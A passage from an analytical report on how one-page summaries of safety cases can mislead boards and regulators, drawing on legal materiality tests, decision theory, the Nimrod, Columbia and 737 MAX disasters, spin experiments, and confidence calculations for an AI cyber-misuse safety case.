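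The three-sentence page is a half-truth in this sense, because mentioning the successful test makes it necessary to include D2. If the writer had not mentioned shutdown, leaving out D2 would look more like a pure omission. The completeness condition is stricter than the rule and rules out both. Other laws require companies to tell investors certain things whether or not they have raised the subject, but a director may have only the page to rely on.

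Every one-page summary omits something, so only material omissions can count against it. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court called an omitted fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. It rejected a looser test, what a shareholder *might* consider important, partly because companies afraid of being sued might bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". A writer who tried to mention every doubt in a one-page summary could bury readers in the same way.

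In this report, an omission is material if the missing fact would change the reader's decision. The Court's definition is broader because it did not require that the missing fact would have changed anyone's vote. The narrower test suits a single page, but writers cannot be certain what would change a director's mind, so they should include anything that has a real chance of doing so.

A doubt can belong in a summary even if it is unlikely to prove correct. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Even if the writer believes that managers would probably obey the shutdown protocol, D2 belongs on the board's page because the harm could be very large if they did not.

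Materiality also depends on the reader, so a page can be faithful while concentrating on one hazard. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses the example of an insulin pump whose safety case covers three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. A page for the nurses who clean the pump and change its tubing could reasonably deal almost entirely with infection, provided the other two hazards make no difference to that work. If the hospital used the same page to decide whether to buy the pump, omitting the blood sugar hazards would be material.

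The page for nurses should have a title such as "Preventing infection from the insulin pump" and a line about where to find the other hazards. Otherwise, a reader could mistake it for a page about the pump's overall safety. The page also shouldn't include the conclusion that the pump is safe, because it covers only one of the three hazards on which that claim depends.

### When a page is enough for a decision

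In papers from 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. His result explains why a one-page summary can be enough for one reader but not another.

Suppose there are several possible states of the world, and a source gives one of several signals depending on which state is the true one. A table A can represent the source, with a row for each state, a column for each signal, and in each cell the probability of that signal in that state. A second source, B, is a *garbling* of A if someone who saw only A's signals could produce B's by following a fixed rule, possibly with some randomness. In matrix form,

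B = A × M

where M is the rule. Each row of M gives the probabilities of B's signals after one particular signal from A, so it adds up to 1. Blackwell proved that A is at least as good as B for every decision-maker, whatever their options, aims and prior beliefs, if and only if B is a garbling of A.

A summary written entirely from the full case contains no information about the system that the case lacks, so a reader with unlimited time and skill would never do worse with the case than with the summary. Blackwell's theorem also implies that if the summary has lost information that a reader cannot recover from it, there is some possible decision for which it is worse than the full case. No real summary can be sufficient for every decision, so its writer has to know which decision it is for.

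For example, a full safety case might put the yearly chance of serious harm at 0.1%, 0.8% or 3%, while the one-page summary gives only "below 1%" or "above 1%". A board will approve the system if the chance is below 1%, and a regulator will permit it if the chance is below 0.5%.

| Figure in the full case | Wording on the page | Right decision for the board (1% limit) | Right decision for the regulator (0.5% limit) |
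|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | "below 1%" | Approve | Permit |
| 0.8% | "below 1%" | Approve | Refuse |
| 3% | "above 1%" | Refuse | Refuse |

A one-page summary is sufficient for a decision if all the safety cases that would be summarized in the same words lead to the same choice. The board approves if the figure is below 1% and refuses if it is above 1%, so it doesn't need the full case to decide. The regulator needs to distinguish 0.1% from 0.8%, so the page is insufficient because it would describe both as "below 1%".

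If the three figures are equally likely beforehand, a regulator with the full case is always right, while one with only the page is right two-thirds of the time. The page reads "above 1%" in a third of cases, and the regulator is then always right. In the other two-thirds it reads "below 1%", and either choice is right only half the time, which gives 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3 overall. Averaging 0.1% and 0.8% does not help, because the result, 0.45%, is just under the limit. A regulator who relied on it would permit the system even when the full case put the chance at 0.8%.

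A page that gives only "below 0.5%" or "above 0.5%" would suit the regulator but not the board, which could no longer tell 0.8% from 3%. Neither of the two pages could be written from the other alone, so neither is better for every reader. The simplest solution is to print the figure itself, which serves both readers and takes up less room than either phrase.

Even the board's page is sufficient only while the board has just two options. If the board could also pay for better monitoring, which would be worth the money at a risk of 0.8% but not at 0.1%, "below 1%" would be too vague for it as well. Boards often have such an option, so a page that shows only whether a risk is within the limit will often leave out what they need, which is the size of the risk.

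An omission is material if two versions of the full case that differ only in the missing item would produce the same page but lead to different decisions. The three-sentence page about monitoring and shutdown would read the same with or without D2 in the case, so omitting D2 is material for any board that would act differently if it knew about D2.

Blackwell's comparison leaves out the effort of reading, which is the reason for having a summary. A board with a good page may well make better decisions than one with 3,000 pages that nobody opens. The comparison also applies only if the reader knows the rule that turned the case into the page. If a writer picks a 1% cut-off after seeing a figure of 0.8%, the reader doesn't know how the page would have looked had the figure been different. Writers should therefore agree the cut-offs with the reader before they know the result.

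### A faithful page about a mistaken safety case

In the earlier safety valve example, if the timer had an unnoticed fault and the valve really takes three seconds to close, a page with the sentence "the valve closed within a second in all hundred tests" would be false. It would still be faithful, because it matches the safety case. Maynez and colleagues also distinguish faithfulness, which is truth to the source, from factuality, which is truth about the world.

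Comparing the summary with the safety case could never reveal the faulty timer. To find it, somebody has to examine the case's evidence, and perhaps the valve itself. If a board hears that an independent reviewer has confirmed the summary's accuracy, some directors will think the reviewer has confirmed that the system is safe. The summary should state whether the reviewer checked its accuracy or the system's safety.

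A summary can also be true but unfaithful to the case. A writer who learned of the faulty timer and quietly changed "a second" to "three seconds" would produce a correct page that no longer matched the case. This would be better than repeating the error, but the board would not learn that the case was wrong, and other parts of the case might depend on the same timer. The writer should report the fault to the owners of the case and, until they have dealt with it, describe it on the page as a newly discovered doubt.

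Under the Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance, people should likewise question the validity of the whole safety case and reassess the system if evidence undermines an argument they had previously accepted. They may have to gather more evidence, make repairs or even take the system out of service. If a summary still repeated the old case in the meantime, it would match the document, but the document's authors would no longer trust the argument it summarised.

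### Do safety cases invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that safety cases tend to err towards concluding that a system is safe. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always find an argument and evidence that a system is safe, whether or not it is. People who set out to prove that a system is safe will focus on the evidence that it is, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Leveson proposes that regulators stop certifying systems on the basis of arguments for their safety.

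If Leveson is right, faithfulness matters much less than it appears to. A summary that accurately condensed a one-sided argument would pass on the argument's bias to more readers.

Supporters of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias is a real danger. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, reject some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and writes that researchers have shown an untainted safety case to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Ladkin (2014) disagrees in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Ladkin works with six to twelve professional assessors and sees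 no systematic bias in how they treat safety cases compared with how others assess civil aircraft. That is a small group of colleagues, and the comparison would at most show that safety cases are no worse than the alternative.

The main reply is that the bias can be remedied by making people look for counter-evidence and report it. ASEMS requires, on paper, that people challenge the evidence and arguments throughout a system's life "in an attempt to refute them". Hawkins proposes a method that makes this challenge part of the writing. After adding each level of the argument, the writers look for ways it could be wrong and deal with them before adding the next. Independent reviewers then examine the result. Hawkins treats the top-level claim, that the insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use, as something to investigate rather than assume.

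Peter Wilkinson helped develop Britain's offshore safety-case system while working for the regulator. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he accepts the point about confirmation bias in Leveson's 2011 paper on safety cases and regulation, and says it is why the British and Australian offshore systems rely so heavily on rigorous challenge by the regulator. He disputes Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, because Leveson's paper gives no source for it and the published North Sea data do not support it. For frontier AI, Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in the developer's safety case.

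These replies answer only part of the objection. A duty to report counter-evidence works once somebody has found it, but Leveson argues that people who want a system to pass will not look very hard. Outside challengers are a better answer because they have less reason to want the system to pass. They still need enough time, skill and access, and the developer has to take their findings seriously. Leveson's remedy has a similar weakness, because an engineer doing a hazard analysis can also hope for a particular result. The objection is a strong reason to distrust a safety case that no independent reviewer has challenged, but a weaker reason to abandon safety cases.

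The completeness condition has the same limitation. It requires the writer to report the serious doubts recorded in the case, but it cannot uncover doubts that nobody looked for. The writer can at least tell the reader how hard people looked. "Four outside engineers spent six weeks trying to refute this case and found two doubts that remain open" is much more useful to a board than "two doubts remain open", which would be equally true if the project manager had thought of both in an hour.

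## How and why summaries mislead decision-makers

Official inquiries into three aviation and space disasters recorded both what the technical documents contained and what information reached decision-makers. The disasters were the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the fire aboard an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019.

### Nimrod: unfinished work presented as finished

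Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that entered RAF service in 1969. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. A Ministry of Defence project team was responsible for the third, and the defence firm QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Haddon-Cave's inquiry, covers in detail the 2004 meetings where BAE Systems handed over its part.

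Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, so these figures can't be added together. Hazard H73, the risk that a hot-air pipe called the cross-feed duct would start a catastrophic fire, was in both. For many of the open hazards, the documents contained only a vague recommendation for further work.

At the handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task and that the others could sign it off. According to Haddon-Cave, it deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. The others could have found out from the reports, but the project team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. On 2 September 2006 fuel ignited in the compartment that contained the duct, and all 14 people on board died.

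In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised unreservedly. The statement did not mention the report's finding that the company had deliberately withheld information.

The meetings probably did less to cause the accident than this account suggests. After the handover, the project team that BAE Systems had misled assessed the outstanding hazards itself and wrongly rated H73, the fatal hazard, "Tolerable".

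The safety case also contained plain errors, which a faithful summary would have repeated. The Military Aviation Authority lists several of them. The safety case credited the compartment with a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist. It described the duct as in use only during engine start, although crews used it throughout the flight. It gave the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling as one in a million flying hours, when by 2006 the operational aircraft were having about one leak a fortnight.

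People at the meeting would also have learned from it that 40% of the hazards were still open. That was a good reason to refuse to sign, whichever hazard later proved fatal, and they didn't need to understand fuel systems to see it.

### Columbia: a test result stretched 640-fold

In a speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) listed "PowerPoint engineering" as one of twelve parallels between the loss of the Nimrod and the loss of Columbia.

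Shortly after Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team had to work out whether the foam had damaged the heat shield. They used Crater, a model that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shield's tiles. In tests, Crater had predicted deeper penetration than occurred, so its predictions appeared cautious.

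The tests had used pieces with a volume of about 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated that the piece that hit Columbia measured 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. Later analysis reduced the ratio to 400. A model that is conservative for small pieces may not be conservative for one several hundred times larger, and the engineers had no test data to show whether it was.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces a slide from the team's briefing, with notes by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. The slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Tufte thought a better title would be "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". The comparison of volumes was on the last line, and Tufte counted six levels of hierarchy for eleven simple sentences. The slide used "significant" or "significantly"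 five times, with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill everyone.

Even after the engineers cut the briefing to fit the schedule, it took 40 minutes. By the time it reached the Mission Management Team, which had to decide what to do, it was a three-minute item. The managers concluded that the foam did not endanger the flight and did not investigate further. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

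A related warning had already disappeared before Columbia's launch. Foam had struck a booster rocket on a flight in October 2002. At the review before the next flight, managers responded by restating earlier assessments of foam loss, and at the review before Columbia's flight nobody discussed the problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that information tends to get "rolled-up" as it rises through a hierarchy, and that weak signals can be lost entirely. While Columbia was in orbit, the head of the management team looked up the earlier justification for continuing to fly and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

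The slide may be more famous than it deserves. Before the briefing, managers had already refused the engineers' request for images of the wing, and recordings show the leader of the management meetings rushing to a predetermined conclusion. A clearer slide might not have changed that conclusion. The slide was also about tiles, whereas the investigators traced the disaster to a hole in a carbon panel on the wing's leading edge. Tufte's notes wrongly blame the tiles. Even so, managers who understood that the tests did not apply would have had a much stronger reason to ask for the images.

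### The 737 MAX: pieces that never met

The problem in the 737 MAX case was that nobody at the regulator had a complete account of one piece of software. The case has no equivalent of the Columbia slide.

That software was MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. It pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and increased how far it could move the stabiliser each time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly, and two airliners crashed, killing 346 people.

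The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, published its findings in October 2019. It found that the FAA had known about MCAS, but the information was fragmented and had gone to disconnected groups. The documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function, and Boeing had not updated all of them as the design changed.

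In 2020, the US Transportation Department's inspector general described one result of this. The FAA's flight-test staff knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general they had not known.

A description of MCAS could therefore be accurate enough for one group and still leave the FAA as a whole badly informed. The danger came from a combination of facts: the software had more power than before, could act soon after take-off, and depended on one sensor, and pilots did not know it was there. Someone who knew only one of these facts had little reason to worry.

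The panel believed that a fully informed FAA would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose. Both judgements are uncertain, and the panel made them knowing about the crashes. Some of the fragmentation was also deliberate, and a better system for sharing documents would not have prevented that part. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about how MCAS worked.

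### Four kinds of distortion

The accidents show four ways a summary, or a set of summaries, can mislead. The last column gives an invented example of each from the cyber-misuse case.

| Distortion | In the accidents | In the cyber-misuse case |
|---|---|---|
| Open items dropped | BAE Systems presented the Nimrod work as complete; NASA's managers stopped discussing the earlier foam strike | "The shutdown plan is in place", with no mention of the doubt that managers would use it |
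| Test results stretched beyond their range | Crater's caution with 3 cubic inches of foam became reassurance about 1,920 | A successful drill becomes proof that a real, costly shutdown would go just as well |
| Caveats buried | The difference in volume was on the last line, under a reassuring title | The headline promises detection within a day; a note at the bottom mentions attacks that went unnoticed for weeks |
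| Pieces that never meet | Flight-test staff knew about low-speed MCAS; certification engineers did not | Three teams each confirm their own step of 1, 5 or 1 days, and nobody notices that the 7-day limit leaves no slack |

Anyone who compares the summary carefully with the case should catch a dropped item or a stretched test result.

A buried caveat is harder to catch than an omitted one because it is on the page. Someone checking the Columbia slide line by line would have found the volumes present and correct. The checker has to ask whether a busy reader would notice the caveat and understand which claim it weakens. A caveat that could change the decision should be next to that claim, in the same size type.

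A reviewer who checks summaries one at a time will also miss cases where two facts matter only in combination but appear in different summaries. Each summary may contain everything its own reader needs for a narrow task. Somebody therefore has to read all the summaries of a safety case together, especially when an organisation has carefully tailored them to different readers.

### How far hindsight weakens the lesson

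The documents look different to people who know what happened next. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people judged an outcome to have been more likely if they knew it had happened. A reader who has heard about the foam immediately notices the last line of the Columbia slide. The investigators knew of this problem and had a specialist brief them on hindsight bias.

At the inquest into the Nimrod deaths, the officer who had led the project team said that they would not have passed the aircraft as safe to fly had they known then what they knew now. PPRuNe's *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan*, a thread on a pilots' web forum, preserves a BBC report of this evidence. The defence is reasonable for the fatal hazard, H73, which took engineering judgement to understand, but much weaker for the unfinished work. The 40% figure was available in 2004, and the 640-fold difference was on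 the slide in 2003. Both were alarming even without hindsight.

Hindsight is a bigger problem for claims about what a better summary would have achieved. Even the physical cause of an accident can be partly inferred. Most of the Nimrod's wreckage disappeared. Haddon-Cave was certain that the duct had ignited the fuel, but he could only rank the possible sources of the fuel. BAE Systems said that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

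Selection bias is a more serious problem than either. Governments investigate crashes, not uneventful flights that followed equally poor briefings. The Columbia investigators noticed that NASA officials kept giving them slides instead of technical reports, so bad slides had presumably preceded many safe landings. The three cases are good evidence of how summaries mislead, but no evidence of how often they do or how much harm results on average.

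### Experiments on slanted summaries

Experiments avoid these problems because researchers can give similar readers different summaries of the same findings and compare their judgements. The best evidence comes from medicine, where doctors often read only a paper's abstract. Medical researchers call it "spin" when a report makes a treatment look beneficial although the trial found no significant benefit on its main measure.

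In a randomised trial called SPIIN, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues (2014) took abstracts of cancer trials with disappointing main results and spin in the conclusions, and rewrote them to remove the spin. They recruited 300 clinicians who had published research, and gave half of them an original abstract and half a rewritten one. The clinicians then rated how beneficial the treatment would be on a scale from 0 to 10.

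Clinicians who read the abstract with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points higher on average than those who read the one without it (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The effect is modest, and the interval only just excludes zero, but these readers were experts who knew how trials work, and both abstracts described the same trial. Those who read the spin also thought the study less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full paper, which suggests that some of them sensed a problem, even though they rated the treatment higher on average.

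A later trial with twice as many participants found no such effect. Kiyomi Shinohara and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 622 Japanese primary care physicians to read abstracts with or without overstated conclusions. The two groups' ratings of the treatment differed by 0.07 points, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.42. Physicians who read an overstated conclusion rated it almost a point less valid, so they evidently noticed the overstatement.

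An important difference between the trials is that Shinohara and colleagues made sure both versions of each abstract clearly reported the result on the main measure, and changed only the conclusion. The most plausible explanation for the trials' different results is that doctors discounted the optimistic conclusion when they could see the disappointing number. This is not certain, because the trials also used different abstracts and different kinds of doctor. It is still encouraging for anyone writing a one-page summary, because it suggests that including the key result may protect readers better than scrutinising every adjective.

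Readers without medical training seem to be much easier to sway. In 2019 Boutron and colleagues reported three trials in which patients and carers read news stories about new treatments, with or without spin. Those who read the stories with spin rated the treatments about two points higher out of ten. The trials did not study company directors, but many directors know as little about cyberattacks or reactor physics as a patient knows about clinical trials.

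### The developer's incentive

Spin can be unintentional, but a developer that wants approval also has a reason to choose carefully what the summary reports. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how far one party can sway another who is perfectly rational and knows exactly how the first party chooses what to report. Their example is a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge, but the same mathematics applies to a developer and a board.

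Suppose 30% of systems are safe, and the board approves a system only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no information, the board would refuse them all. If the developer reported the truth about each one, the board would approve 30%.

The developer can do better by committing in advance to a rule. It will report "acceptable" for every safe system and also for some fraction q of the unsafe ones. When the board reads "acceptable", the chance that the system is safe is then

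P(safe | "acceptable") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

The board approves as long as this is at least 0.5, which means that 0.7q can be no more than 0.3. The largest q that works is 3/7. For every 100 systems, the result is:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page reads "acceptable" | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Page reads "not acceptable" | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The developer wins approval 60% of the time, twice as often as with honest reporting, and half the approved systems are unsafe. The board knows this but still approves them, because a 50% chance that a system is safe is just enough to justify approval.

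The page does not help the board make better decisions. A threshold of 50% means that the board considers approving an unsafe system as bad as refusing a safe one. It makes 30 errors whether it follows the page and approves 30 unsafe systems, or ignores the page and refuses everything, including the 30 safe systems. With honest reporting, it would have made no errors.

A board that requires a higher probability of safety approves fewer unsafe systems. The highest approval rate the developer can obtain is the share of safe systems divided by the probability the board requires, here 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. If the board required a 90% chance of safety, that rate would fall to 0.3 / 0.9, or one in three. The developer could then get only 1 in 21 of the unsafe systems approved, though these would still make up one in ten of the approved systems.

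The developer gains by binding itself to this commitment. Without it, the developer could write "acceptable" for every system once the results are in, and a board that expected this would ignore the page and refuse every system. One way for the developer to bind itself is to choose the tests and the pass marks before running the tests. In the cyber-misuse case, it could choose exercises so narrow that every safe model and three in seven of the dangerous ones stay below the danger level.

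A summary of those exercises could match the full case in every sentence and still mislead a board, because the developer's choice of tests would already have shaped the results. Agreeing the cut-offs before anyone knows the results is therefore not enough. The board, or somebody independent of the developer, also needs a say in choosing the tests and cut-offs.

This model omits some reasons real developers have for restraint, including lawsuits, their reputation, and a wish not to hurt people. But it also assumes that the board knows the developer's rule. A board that took "acceptable" at face value could do worse than one that refused everything.

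### When silence should count as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their models, a seller can withhold information but cannot lie, because the buyer can verify whatever the seller discloses. If the buyer is suspicious enough, the seller reveals nearly everything.

Suppose a system's yearly risk of serious harm is equally likely to be 1%, 2%, 3% or 4%, and only the developer knows which. If every developer kept quiet, the board would assume the average, 2.5%. Developers with a risk of 1% or 2% would then gain by disclosing it. Silence would now imply 3% or 4%, an average of 3.5%, so a developer with a risk of 3% would disclose too. Only a developer with a risk of 4% would have nothing to gain, and the board could infer the risk from its silence.

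By this reasoning, a board that receives a summary with no count of open hazards should assume there are many. If the project team and QinetiQ had assumed this in 2004, BAE Systems would have gained nothing by withholding the count.

The argument holds only if the board knows that the developer has the information. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if the developer might not have it, silence is no longer conclusive, and developers with bad results can pass for developers with no results. A page that does not mention how managers would behave in a real shutdown might come from a developer that investigated and was alarmed, or from one that never investigated. Asking the developer directly removes much of this ambiguity, because it then has to disclose the result, admit that it never looked, or lie.

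People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, tested the theory with a laboratory game in which one player saw a secret number and could either disclose it truthfully or stay silent. That player earned more if the other player guessed high, while the guesser earned more for being accurate. Players disclosed high numbers and tended to withhold low ones. Many guessers responded to silence by guessing too high, so withholding a low number earned more than disclosing it.

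Forcing people to disclose did not solve the problem. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), a second experiment by the same three economists, players had to report the secret number truthfully but could present it as a long string of numbers that added up to it. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and profited because the other players made systematic mistakes in reading them. These reports resemble caveats buried in a long document, and the result suggests that requiring developers to disclose every doubt would achieve little unless they also had to do so clearly.

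In the first experiment, guessers became more suspicious when they learned the true number after each round. A board seldom gets such feedback, because serious accidents are rare even among systems that nobody should have approved. Directors can therefore misread a summary's omissions for years without finding out.

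## Stating confidence on one page

"The system is acceptably safe" is a poor headline for a one-page safety case because it leaves out the size of the remaining risk and the writers' confidence in their argument.

Suppose a board approves systems whose yearly chance of serious harm is below 1%. One team puts the chance for its system at 0.1% but is only 60% confident that its argument is right. Another team puts the chance at 0.8% and is 99% confident. Both could sincerely write "acceptably safe". Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that combines the two figures:

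overall risk = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here P is the confidence that the argument is right, R₁ is the risk if it is right, and R₂ is the risk if it is wrong. If R₂ is 10% for both systems, the results are:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the writers claim (R₁) | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Confidence in the argument (P) | 60% | 99% |
| Overall risk | 4.06% | 0.89% |

The system with the lower claimed risk is more than four times as dangerous as the other, and its overall risk is far above the board's limit. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The result depends heavily on R₂, which is hard to estimate. If R₂ were 2%, the first system's overall risk would be 0.86%, just under the limit. A board that sees only the claimed risk has no reason to ask about R₂.

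Readers also can't tell from "acceptably" how much risk the writers consider acceptable. Barrett and colleagues suggest defining an unacceptable risk in figures, for example as more than an X% probability of losing over $Y billion. Once the writers have chosen X and Y, a director can see the threshold and disagree with it.

### The 7-day claim in numbers

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate the confidence in one part of the cyber-misuse case, the claim that the developer needs at most 7 days to detect a novel attack and take the model offline. They made up the inputs to illustrate the method, so the results are not evidence about any real model.

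Seven parts of the argument need a probability. Three are the sub-claims, given their evidence, and three are side-claims about that evidence, one for each sub-claim. The seventh is the side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay, estimated at 0.8.

| Step | Sub-claim, given its evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
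| Update the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

If the seven parts are independent, multiplying them gives the probability that all of them hold:

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

A more cautious method adds up the doubt about each part, which is 1 minus that part's probability. The total is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5. Subtracting this from 1 gives −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to 0 because a probability can't be negative. As Bloomfield and Rushby say, this method doesn't assume independence, because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly describe it as assuming independence too.

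The probability that all seven parts hold also has an upper limit of 60%, which is the probability that the weakest part holds. The same inputs are therefore compatible with anything from 0 to 60%, depending on how the parts are related, and the 17% figure rests on one particular assumption about that relationship.

Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards to find what 95% confidence in the 7-day claim would require. If the seven parts share the permitted 5% doubt equally, each can have only about 0.7%, so each needs about 99.3% confidence. Multiplying the confidences instead of adding the doubts gives almost the same answer, because the seventh root of 0.95 is 0.9927. Someone who made 140 judgements at that level should expect to get one wrong. Barrett and colleagues think this level would be extremely difficult to reach for any claim in the fragment, which is only a small piece of the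 full case.

The 17% is the chance that every part of the argument holds. It is easy to misread as an 83% chance that the developer would miss the 7-day limit, but the developer could meet the limit even if one part failed. For example, if detection took two days and the update took three, the model would still be offline on the sixth day.

### Objections to the calculation

The parts are probably not independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget and the same people may support all three steps, so a round of cuts could weaken them together. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked this example and argue that multiplication is nevertheless exact here, because each sub-claim already assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The rule for such a chain is:

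P(all three) = P(detect) × P(update, given detection) × P(shutdown, given both)

That is a fair reading of the sub-claims, but whoever supplies the numbers has to read them the same way. An expert estimating the chance of a prompt shutdown must assume the company has just found a serious attack, not that it is operating normally.

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate 21.8% for the same example because they leave out the side-claim about delays. The difference between 17% and 22% illustrates another objection, that more thorough cases score lower. A developer could raise its score by deleting that side-claim without making delays any less likely. Bloomfield and Rushby had earlier suggested correcting for this by hand. Barrett and colleagues reply that such corrections are subjective and make the result harder for others to reproduce.

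Bloomfield and Rushby now choose the formula for combining confidences according to how the sub-claims support the claim, and no longer recommend either multiplication or adding doubts for general use. For three sub-claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, adding the doubts gives a confidence of 0.55. If each sub-claim is instead a separate line of support for the same conclusion, with independent doubts, the confidence is 0.997. A confidence figure therefore means very little unless the writer also explains how the team calculated it.

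The new method can give odd results too. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automatic code analysis gives 90%. The doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are different enough, and get 89.5%. That is less than the 95% from testing alone, even though a second piece of favourable evidence should not make the claim less credible.

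NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques in the best-known critique, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study. Graydon and Holloway then altered some of the examples. In one, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

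Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is sound, and a side-claim with 0.01% confidence would fail that check. This answers the extreme examples, but not the complaint that nobody has tested the techniques properly. The same check also rules out the 17%, because the 7-day fragment has two unresolved defeaters, the doubts about slow detection (D1) and reluctance to shut down (D2). Barrett and colleagues themselves note that until the team resolves a defeater, any probability attached to the claims above it is meaningless. Under the method's rules, the page should therefore read "not yet supported" instead of "17%".

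### What the figures are good for

*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls its ways of measuring confidence from outside the argument "fairly weak". It says the figures are mainly useful for comparisons, such as deciding how much effort a system deserves given its risk, and Barrett and colleagues agree.

In the 7-day fragment, Barrett and colleagues suppose that refuting D1 would raise the figure for detection from 0.6 to 0.85, which lifts the overall result from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting D2 would raise the figure for shutdown from 0.8 to 0.9 and the overall result to only 0.20. On these inputs, refuting D1 would help more. This ranking is more robust than the 0.17 figure because the parts are multiplied together, so the values of the other five don't affect it. It still depends on guesses about how much each refutation would help.

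Such comparisons belong in the safety team's working papers, since a board does not need them to decide. If the board wants an absolute figure, Bloomfield and Rushby advise building the probability into the claim. The top-level claim might become "the yearly probability of cyber-misuse harm above $1 billion is no more than 1%". The writers would then have to defend the 1% with evidence, and reviewers could challenge it like any other claim. This is better than attaching a percentage to a finished argument, but it requires data that AI developers may not have.

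### A graphic with four ratings

Barrett and colleagues think executives understand confidence best from a picture with a few clarifying words and numbers. They propose a graphic that rates four factors. The last column of this table shows what a one-page summary would need to include under each heading for the 7-day claim.

| Factor | Question it answers | For the 7-day claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence quality | Is the evidence reliable and sufficient? | One successful shutdown drill; past attacks suggest detection will be slow |
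| Argument quality | Do the claims follow from the evidence? | The assumptions are explicit, but the schedule has no slack |
| Expert agreement | Do reviewers with different interests accept the argument? | Who reviewed it, and where they disagreed |
| Numerical confidence | What probability did the team calculate? | 17%, if the parts are independent |

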